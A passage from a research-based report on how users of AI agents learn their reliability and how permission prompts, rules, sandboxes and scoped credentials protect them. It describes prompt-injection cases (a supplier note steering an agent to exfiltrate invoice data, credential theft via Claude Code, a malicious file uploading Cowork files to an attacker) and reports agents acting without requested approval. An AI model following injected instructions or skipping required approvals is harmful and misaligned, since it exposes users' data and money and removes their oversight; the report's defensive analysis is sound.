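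The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than benchmarks. He says that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's.

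None of these figures come from household errands. Ordinary users delegate longer tasks mainly by asking for more at once, such as booking a whole holiday instead of just a flight.

An agent's access can grow in a single step. Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps* (2026) reported that Muse can use other apps to send emails and make payments. Gangwar's *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (2026) reported that Muse would also track expenses in users' bank accounts. Someone who connects a bank account after the agent has sent 200 good emails has not yet seen how it handles money.

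Attackers also adapt, and they choose when to strike, so users can learn little about them from a run of tasks without incident. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI may have played a part in many of these breaches.

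Fast adoption means most users are beginners. Reuters reported that people had downloaded Muse more than ten million times by 18 November, 71 days after its launch. If downloads were steady, the average person had had the app for about five weeks. If each user gave it five tasks a day and one task in 1,000 failed, 84% of users would not yet have had a failure.

### Whether consistency improves as fast as capability

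Outdated trust would do less harm if agents became more dependable as quickly as they became more capable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA requires web browsing and file handling, while τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes.

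Each model attempted every task five times. Its consistency on a task was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that always succeeded or always failed scored 1, one that succeeded four times scored 0.36, and one that succeeded three times scored 0.04.

Consistency stayed low and improved little. A broader reliability score, which also covered stated confidence and the ability to cope with faults and rewording, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, so a user who gets good results with one phrasing may not get them with another.

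Other measures did improve. The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and most violations were not severe. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and their τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found a similar gap between what an agent can do and what it does every time. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. On the roughly 42% of tasks it solved in some attempts but not others, one success would have been a poor guide to the next attempt.

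Newer models may have narrowed this gap on tasks they usually get right. In a small sample of five OpenAI models, Nadgir and colleagues found that the more accurate ones were also more consistent. This is partly a mathematical necessity, because if a model's overall accuracy a is at least one half, its average consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.88 for one that is right 97% of the time. The gap can widen again when people move on to harder tasks.

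Asking the agent how confident it is may not help. The models that Nadgir and colleagues tested succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none did better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, recent models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely than earlier models' did, but on the GAIA benchmark they were not noticeably better at telling which answers were wrong.

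### When an update breaks what users have learned

An update can make an agent better on average and still leave its user worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with an AI suggesting answers. Workers who accepted a suggestion gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead choose "compute", which always gave the correct answer but paid nothing.

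Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every suggestion earned workers nothing on average either. To make money, they had to learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a new version that was right 85% of the time. They did better if it made only the kinds of mistakes the old version had made. If it made new kinds of mistakes, they did worse than workers who kept the old version, because they had to relearn the pattern of mistakes.

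The table uses the game's payments to show how large the effect could be. It covers the case of a worker who knows exactly where the old version makes mistakes, and an incompatible update that makes all its mistakes in situations where she trusts it.

| Marvin's version | Earnings per 100 objects before she adjusts | After she adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, 80% accurate | n/a | $3.20 |
| 85% accurate, no new kinds of mistakes | $3.20 | $3.40 |
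| 85% accurate, all mistakes in new places | $0.20 | $3.40 |

In the last case, her knowledge of the old version is worse than useless. She would have earned $1.00 by accepting everything.

Bansal and colleagues also simulated six updates to systems that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. The new versions were more accurate overall but got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old ones had got right. These updates were drastic, increasing the training examples from 200 to 5,000, and a minor update to an agent may preserve many more of the old version's correct results.

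Later research suggests that users don't always notice when an update makes an AI worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update had reduced its performance. It also cites evidence from Pareek and colleagues that telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people take longer to adjust when they cannot see what an update has changed. Marvin's users could recover because they saw the result of each decision immediately. The bus driver may not know that his agent has changed, and he will get no feedback on many of its mistakes.

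### Learning for 600 days about an agent that changes every 90

At five tasks a day, the driver needs about 600 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure from an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks. If the agent changes every 90 days, he will be on its seventh version by then. Each version handles only 450 tasks for him, so there is a 64% chance that he never sees it fail.

How much this matters depends on how much of the old evidence still applies. Suppose a share r survives each change, so that a task completed by the previous version counts as r tasks, and one completed by the version before that counts as r². Just before each update, the amount of evidence he has approaches

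450 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 450 / (1 − r)

tasks, however many years he uses the agent. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to a perfect record, giving the highest failure rate that the evidence leaves plausible.

| Evidence that survives each update | Most evidence he can ever have | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 tasks | 1 in 150 |
| 50% | 900 tasks | 1 in 300 |
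| 85% | 3,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,500 tasks | 1 in 1,500 |

If less than 85% of a user's evidence about an agent still applies after each update, he can never show from his own experience that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Even if 90% still applies, showing this will take him about 970 days instead of 600. He has no good way to find out how much still applies, and for an account he has just connected, it may be close to none.

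### Why users may not need to catch up

If updates make an agent safer, a user with an outdated estimate of its reliability will be too cautious. Suppose each 90-day update halves the failure rate, starting from one in 1,000. The driver can expect 0.45 failures from the first version, 0.225 from the second, and only 0.9 in total however long he uses the agent. He has a 41% chance of never having a failure. He would not learn the agent's true reliability, but this would do him little harm.

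Some bad updates would also be easy to spot. If a new version visibly failed one task in 20, he would see a failure after four days on average.

However, better agents help less if people respond by giving them more to do. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of a task and has a 27-hour horizon, the highest that Kinniment and colleagues report for public models on their newer tasks. It would fail in about 2.5% of one-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon would cut that to 1.3%, but a user who then moved to two-hour tasks would be back at 2.5%, with more at stake in each.

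General rules are a stronger reason for optimism, because they can still work after the agent changes. A user who checks actions that are costly and hard to undo needs only a rough idea of the agent's reliability. With the earlier figures of 30 cents a check and 80% of failures caught, a $3,000 transfer is worth checking if the agent fails more than about once in 8,000 transfers, while a $5 reminder is worth checking only if it fails more than about once in 13. A user who estimates the failure rate at one in 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction and still make the right choice about both.

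Such rules may also work against attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre said the recent attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

A rule about checking only works if the user gets a chance to check. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The rule also misses harm from actions that seem safe, such as reading a file that contains a password. People also forget rules. A three-minute lesson on investment fraud had no detectable effect after six months, which is about how long the driver's agent takes to go through two versions.

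### Learning from other people

Users can learn from other people's experience as well as their own. Together they see far more failures than any one of them does, and a single news report can describe more failures than most of its readers will ever experience.

Getting the news to users is difficult. In *What breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) checked the web browsing of 303 people on their home computers for visits to pages about six major security incidents. One was the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed the personal information of almost 150 million people. Only 16% of participants visited a page about any of the six. Of 59 participants probably affected by the Equifax breach, 15 read about it.

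These figures exclude television, conversations, and headlines that people saw but did not click. The records also covered only about 57% of participants' browsing. If people read about incidents at the same rate on their other devices, the share would still be below 30%.

Of the participants who read about an incident, 73% went on to visit other pages about it or about security in general. They made up about 12% of all participants, and visiting a page does not show that they changed a password. Older and more technically skilled people were more likely to read about incidents, so the news may often not reach the people who would struggle most to learn the same lesson on their own.

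Still, more people could learn of failures from news than from their own experience. If four in five failures are silent, only about 9% of users like the driver would notice one within 90 days.

Many people rely on those around them instead. *Digital Security* (2022), a telephone survey of four groups at higher risk online, found that in all four groups, friends and family were among the most used sources for learning about security. *The efficacy potential of cyber security advice as presented in news articles* (2023) describes such informal learning as the main way adults learn about the world, but often a haphazard one.

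The information people pass on may also be too general. In *Shifting Engagement With Cybersecurity* (2026), hacking and data breaches were the topics friends shared most often. A warning about hackers doesn't help someone judge whether last week's update made an agent worse at handling refunds.

Social learning can change behaviour when it is specific and timely. Bhagavatula and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to adopt security features on a social network after learning that their friends used them. Chrome users also heeded more warnings on the day in 2013 when news outlets urged people to do so.

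News of an agent's failures can arrive late. Reuters published its report on Muse's mishaps 71 days after the launch. If Meta changed the agent every 90 days, readers would have had less than three weeks to apply what they learned before the next version replaced it. A lesson about the kind of access that caused the mishaps would stay useful for longer.

### Which conditions favour each side

Learning is most likely to keep pace when people can spot mistakes quickly and easily, and when updates remove old mistakes without adding new kinds. Bansal and colleagues summarise fuller results in which people found it easier to learn where an AI went wrong when its errors followed a simple pattern and did not occur at random. For example, a user can learn to double-check return flights if an agent always mishandles them, but can't learn which bookings to check if the agent occasionally mishandles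 any of them.

Users' learning is likely to fall behind when an agent's worst mistakes are rare or give no visible sign, and each update changes where they occur. News and friends won't help much if nobody has noticed the problem, and attackers who steal credentials have a strong incentive to hide the theft.

Users also control some of the pace of change. The driver cannot stop a company from updating its model or criminals from trying new tricks, but he can decide which accounts to connect and how much to ask for at once. If he uses the agent only for flights and reminders for a year, much of what he learns may stay relevant. If he connects another account after every good month, he will keep facing tasks where he has no experience.

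## Interventions that help the user decide

Users who limit what an agent can reach still have to answer its questions. Designers can change what those questions show, when they appear and how much thought they require. A change helps if users stop more harmful actions without blocking more legitimate ones, which in signal detection terms means higher sensitivity (d′) and not only a greater readiness to say no. The improvement must also last once the design is familiar and be worth the time it takes.

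Most agents already leave some decisions to the user. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products available in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while working, 14 accepted written rules, and 16 let users set limits, such as which folders the agent could open. Wang and colleagues argue that none of these methods combines strong protection with little effort for the user.

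### What an approval prompt can show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmful request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to check some suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

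| What the prompt shows | In this example | What the user must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw command | The code that sends report.csv | What the code does |
| Effect | "Email report.csv to the auditor" | What the file contains |
| History | The user's restriction and every step so far | Which steps matter |
| Cumulative consequence | The file contains full invoice data and would go to the auditor | Whether this breaks the restriction |

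Zhong and colleagues found that coding agents often show only the raw command, which most people without technical training could not interpret. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from an action.

Hossain and colleagues tested four designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 assigned to each design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents or purchases, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The first design gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but highlighted the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence. The values of d′ and c in the table are calculated from the pooled approval rates.

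| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests denied | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Median time per decision | 16 s | 23 s | 39 s | 33 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 44 | 43 |

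Better information seems to have made people both more discerning and more suspicious. With the consequence design, they approved fewer than half as many harmful requests as with the short description, but they also denied more legitimate ones, took twice as long and found the work much harder.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence design than with the full log, but the plausible range is from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence design and did not find the work noticeably harder or easier.

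The consequence design had no advantage when the harm depended on how several steps were connected. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either design. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events, and that a diagram might work better.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the consequences. In a separate test, the software meant to produce these statements recognised 107 of 120 violations. Someone who learned to rely on the statements might approve the 13 it missed without checking them.

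Even a correct refusal may leave the user unsure what the agent will do next. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who had denied several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A prompt could state what the agent will do if the user refuses and whether the refusal also covers other ways of getting the same result.

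### Approving a plan

An agent can also present its whole plan before it starts, so that the user makes one decision instead of many. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and six simulated errands, from setting alarms to paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct or replace its actions as it carried out each step, and others could do both or neither. The table shows how often the agent completed three of the errands correctly, and the average for all six.

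| | Neither | Edited the plan | Supervised the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six errands | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchanges, where the agent had put two transactions into one step and would otherwise have carried out only one. But for the alarms, participants' edits made a sound plan worse. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary, which only people supervising the steps had a chance to correct.

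Involving people did not improve how well their trust matched the quality of the agent's work. Participants who could not edit the plans distrusted, on average, 13% of the flawed ones and 13% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of zero. Many of the flawed plans looked plausible, with clear steps that covered most of the request.

This result makes the participants' judgment look slightly worse than it was. He et al. asked whether people trusted a plan to produce the correct outcome, but scored the answers by whether the plan was perfect. The credit card plan was imperfect, but the agent still paid the bill correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. It was not reasonable to trust the plan for the currency exchanges, which failed every time without editing, yet between 80% and 89% of people who could not edit that plan trusted it.

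Editing an agent's plans and supervising its steps both increased people's workload and lowered their confidence. A plan to search for flights, pick the cheapest suitable one and pay for it could look perfect to the bus driver and still get him the wrong flight. He would probably do better to approve the flight itself just before the agent pays, when he can see the date, airport and price.

### Rules written in advance

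Users can settle some permission questions in advance by writing standing rules for an agent. Yan (2026) tested such rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

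One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automatic review first | Wrote rules first |
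|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions carried out | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Necessary actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | About 2% |
| Approval prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules were the least protected. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved each action. They saw fewer prompts but did not reliably save time over a single day, and their effort ratings did not differ reliably from the other groups'. Participants felt highly in control with all three designs, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

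Yan later added participants to the rules group alone, which could have made the groups less comparable. But the disadvantage was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the randomly assigned participants. The table's figure of about 2% for necessary actions comes from the 16 rule-writers in that sample. They blocked fewer actions of both kinds, so they seem to have been more willing to approve actions in general, not simply worse at telling the two kinds apart.

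Few of the rules settled in advance whether the agent could act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and 15 ran automatically. Yan argues that "ask" only postpones the decision, although it looks like a cautious compromise.

Postponing the decision doesn't explain why people then made a more permissive choice. The rule-writers approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Part of the gap exists because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts again. But if we count every action that a "never" rule blocked as a refusal, the rule-writers still approved 58%. They didn't rush either, taking about nine seconds per prompt compared with eight in the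 other group.

The rule-writers may have approved more because writing rules made them feel they had already been careful, much as phishing training may give employees a false sense of security. Yan did not test this explanation, and the experiment cannot establish the cause.

Some of the unrequested actions were also ones a user might welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which almost everyone allowed. Without that action, approval rates fall to 32% in the group asked to approve every action and 61% among the rule-writers, so the gap remains. The two groups approved reading private messages, a clearer case of harm, in 35% and 74% of prompts respectively.

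Broad categories make it hard to choose "always" or "never" as a rule. Someone who never lets an agent spend money cannot use it to book a taxi, but someone who always allows spending may end up with a $25 lounge pass. For private information, "never" would have stopped both unrequested actions without blocking anything necessary, but the 35 rule-writers had no way to know that when they chose, and only ten picked it.

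### Narrower permissions

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tried to make permanent permission less risky by limiting what it covers. When an agent asks to email an attachment, the usual "Always Allow" button would let it email any file to anyone. Their software, ConLeash, lets users allow, for example, only attachments from one folder to one recipient, and the agent has to ask again before sending a file from somewhere else.

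Sixteen people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual buttons. They granted lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual buttons. Those permissions let the agent carry out 41.9% of its later actions without another prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and they rated it less disruptive.

Giving lasting permission more often is an improvement only if people choose suitable limits. A preference for ConLeash doesn't show that they did, or that they stopped more harmful actions. The participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of them used agents every day. Thirteen said they normally clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, so the narrower options may be most helpful to people with this habit.

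Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. The software enforced 45 of them correctly but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos", which is how an ordinary user might phrase a rule. The prohibitions concerned specific things people wanted to protect, which may be easier to decide about than Yan's broad categories.

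Users also need to be able to change or withdraw permissions as they learn more about an agent. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly allowed this. The five commercial agents they tested in May and June 2026 generally did better, but old sessions of Anthropic's Claude Cowork kept access to folders, and the app gave users no way to revoke it.

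Michael and Roesner also found that an agent can act without asking even when the user has chosen to be asked. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, because it had inferred permission from the user's request. That may be convenient, but a user who sees no prompt could wrongly conclude that the agent has done nothing requiring approval.

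### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing requires people to think about a decision before they can accept the software's answer. It began in fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong, but that they liked the most effective versions least.

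Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with 214 participants, using an AI's plans for writing tasks. Before accepting the AI's work, some had to identify the assumptions behind its plan, some had to predict what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. A control group answered no questions.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental workload. Asking it together with the question about changing a step was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so designers who followed their preferences would have chosen the weaker intervention.

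An agent booking a flight could similarly ask the driver to confirm its assumption that he can fly from any airport within 100 miles. This directs his attention to something he knows about, which a delay or an extra click does not.

A question that helps users decide whether to approve a writing plan may not help them decide whether to approve a payment. An intervention that reduces overreliance is useful only if people also continue to accept good work. And if an agent asked people for assumptions dozens of times a day, they might soon type the first thing that came to mind.

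Requiring users to approve a tool's work may not make them examine it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people about an AI tool for reviewing research papers that makes users approve its work at several stages. After using it for a short time, 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The survey did not measure how carefully they checked.

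### Confidence displays

Researchers have tried many other ways to calibrate trust. A review of 96 studies by Wischnewski and colleagues groups these methods by timing. Some give people training or information about a system's reliability before they use it. Others show warnings, confidence levels or explanations during use, or give feedback afterwards on how well the person or the system performed. Nearly every approach tested in several studies had mixed results.

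Displaying the system's confidence helped people calibrate their trust in some studies, particularly when the display changed with conditions. In one experiment, showing probabilities for the system's possible answers did not help. Other studies found that uncertainty displays increased workload, or led to overtrust when the displays were unreliable. Zhang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that confidence scores improved calibration but that this alone was not enough to improve decisions made with AI.

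One promising approach is to warn people only when they seem to be making a mistake. Okamura and Yamada built a system that showed a cue when someone relied on it too much or too little. People who saw these cues performed better than people who saw the system's reliability all the time. However, the software must be able to detect when its answer is likely to be wrong.

Suppose an agent fails at one task in 1,000 and marks 2% of its tasks as uncertain.

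| | Good confidence signal | Useless confidence signal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks marked uncertain, out of 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of all failures among them | 80% | 2% |
| Chance that a marked task has failed | 4% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an unmarked task has failed | 0.02% | 0.1% |

With the good signal, the driver could find most failures by checking one task in 50. The useless signal would waste his time on the marked tasks and might falsely reassure him about the rest. Current agents may be closer to the useless case, since the models that Nadgir and colleagues tested could not distinguish their successes from their failures.

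### Explanations

Explanations have a poor record of helping people decide. Among the experiments that Wischnewski and colleagues review, visual explanations improved calibration in one, explaining individual predictions had no effect in another, and in a third, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were worse at spotting a system's mistakes when they could see more of how it worked, possibly because they had too much to take in.

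Hossain and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) to argue that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make verification easier. "I chose this flight because it best fits your needs" sounds reassuring but gives the driver nothing to check, while "This flight lands at 14:10 and your daughter's email says she is free from 15:00" lets him check both facts against their sources.

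Hossain and colleagues describe an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) that tested an interface for reviewing the steps an agent had taken. The interface helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. People may assume that a tool that helped them find one error has helped them find every error.

### Rare harm and familiar prompts

None of the five experiments on approvals, plans, rules, narrower permissions and forced questions tested whether people habituate to the new design. Hossain's sessions lasted about 20 minutes and Yan's about 11, and participants in He's study expected to spend half an hour. If the driver's agent took ten actions per task and asked about each one, it would take him less than two tasks to see as many prompts as Hossain's volunteers did.

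In the three-week app store experiment, students grew less careful even though the requests were short, and even when their appearance kept changing. Nobody knows whether people would still read a 33-second statement of consequences after seeing hundreds of them.

Harm was also far too common in these experiments to represent daily life. Half of Hossain's requests were harmful, as were up to 39% of Yan's actions. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, and people behaved exactly as Hossain's volunteers did, replacing the short description with the consequence design would stop one more harmful action in about 3,200 requests. Over those requests, users would also deny about 190 more legitimate ones and spend 15 more hours deciding. At 50 prompts a day, the driver would take just over two months to reach 3,200 requests.

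A detailed prompt might be worth the user's time if the harmful action would empty his bank account, but not if it would subscribe him to a newsletter. Showing the prompt only for transfers and other actions he cannot undo would take much less of his time, and he might keep reading it because it was unusual. The prevalence effect could still make the real benefit smaller than the calculation suggests.

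In a better test, researchers would give ordinary users an agent for several months and occasionally insert a harmful request that the researchers could safely block. Comparing the first week with the last would show whether people kept refusing these requests and approving legitimate ones. The researchers could also remove the new design for half the participants partway through, to see whether they had learned anything from it that they could use without it.

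## Interventions that leave less for the user to judge

An approval prompt, however clear, fails if the user doesn't read it. Other measures limit the damage from a mistake or fraud whether or not the user has learned anything. Some of the most widely used are login methods that don't work on a fake site.

### Logins that fail on a fake site

A password works for anyone who knows it, so a criminal only has to get someone to type it into a convincing copy of their bank's site. Codes sent by text message have the same weakness, because the fake site can pass the code to the real one within seconds. A passkey is a credential, usually stored on a phone or computer, that replaces the password with a calculation tied to one site. A security key is a small separate device that does the same job. They work as follows:

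1. During setup, the device creates two linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key, sends the public key to the bank and records the bank's web address.
2. At each login, the bank's site sends a new random number.
3. The browser checks the address of the page that is asking and looks for a passkey recorded for that address.
4. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
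5. The device uses the private key to sign the random number and the address.
6. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

A fake site has a different address, so the browser finds no passkey for it and the login stops, even if the user suspects nothing. A criminal who intercepts a signature cannot reuse it, because the next login uses a different random number. Breaking into the bank's database would reveal only public keys, which cannot log anyone in.

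According to figures on account hijacking that Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. People who choose security keys may be more careful than others, but the way the keys work is a good reason to credit them with most of the difference.

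About 5 billion passkeys are in use, according to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes them. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled at least one. Many of these consumers still have passwords on other accounts. If a site accepts a password as well as a passkey, a fake version of the site can ask for the password instead.

Employers have been slow to require stronger logins. Sataua (2026), in *'The gap was not the awareness'*, describes a survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals, published by Yubico and Okta, two companies that sell login security. Although 82% of respondents had received security training from their employer, 23% said their organisation did not require a login step beyond the password on every application.

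Passkeys protect only the login. They don't stop a user from logging in to the real bank and sending money to a fraudster, and they don't restrict an agent in a browser where the user is already logged in.

### Giving an agent less than a password

Large American banks have detected agents they had not vetted in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Many of these customers had probably given the agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. With a password, an agent can usually do everything the customer can until the password changes.

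An access token can be much narrower. It might let the driver's agent read his calendar for an hour but not change it or open his email. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code when it runs on Anthropic's servers. The agent holds a limited credential that works only with a service outside its workspace. That service checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the part of a project it was given, and then adds the real credential. The agent cannot leak the real credential because it never holds it.

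The table compares this with other ways of limiting an agent.

| Limit | Harm it bounds | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expiring token | Actions the token doesn't cover, and misuse after it expires | Misuse of whatever it does cover, including leaks of anything the agent can read |
| Spending cap | The amount lost in a given period | Repeated small losses, and any harm that isn't financial |
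| Delay before an action takes effect | Mistakes that someone spots in time | Mistakes that nobody looks for |
| Undo | Deleted files, changed settings and some bookings | Emails already read, leaked secrets and money already withdrawn |
| Isolated workspace | Damage to files and accounts outside it | Damage inside it, and leaks through permitted connections |

A spending cap protects people less if they are slow to notice a problem:

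largest loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

With a cap of $200 a day, the driver could lose up to $1,400 if he checks his account weekly, and $6,000 if he checks monthly. Adding a monthly cap of $500 would reduce the possible loss, but it would also stop him from booking an expensive flight.

Delaying an agent's action can make the user's check more valuable. In the earlier example, checking a $3,000 transfer was worth $2.40 before the money left the account but only 48 cents afterwards. If the bank held every large transfer by an agent for a day, the driver could check in the evening and still get the full $2.40. A delay would be less suitable for booking a flight, because the price might rise overnight.

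### Isolated workspaces

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, restricts which files an agent can open and which internet addresses it can contact. It needs both restrictions because an agent with an open internet connection could send out any private file it can read, and one with access to the whole computer might find a way around the limits on its connection.

Isolation can also reduce interruptions, because the agent doesn't need to ask about actions that stay inside the workspace. It cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. If the driver's agent asked about 50 actions a day, the same cut would leave him with eight prompts.

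Anthropic uses stricter isolation for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, because it doesn't expect people without technical training to judge computer commands. Cowork runs commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can open only the folders the user chooses. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Each session gets its own limited token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

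In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but told it to send login credentials to an outside server. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Safeguards that check whether an action matches the user's request could not help, because the instruction came from the user. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the connection would have stopped the theft.

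Permitted connections can still leak data. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, and outside researchers showed that a malicious file could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to that account. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only the session's own token.

Many of the limits people want are hard to express as lists of files and addresses. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that people had written for a coding agent. Built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them according to an automatic count, but human checkers agreed with only about 35% of those matches, so the true figure is probably around 6%. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which a list of permitted commands cannot check.

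### Software that decides for the user

Enforcing such rules requires interpreting them, which AI models can do to some extent. One approach is to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans which personal data they would let an imaginary assistant share in various situations. They trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's other choices and those of similar people.

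The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Restricting it to confident answers raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but it then decided only 25.9% of requests and would have had to leave the rest to the user. For payment details, it refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed.

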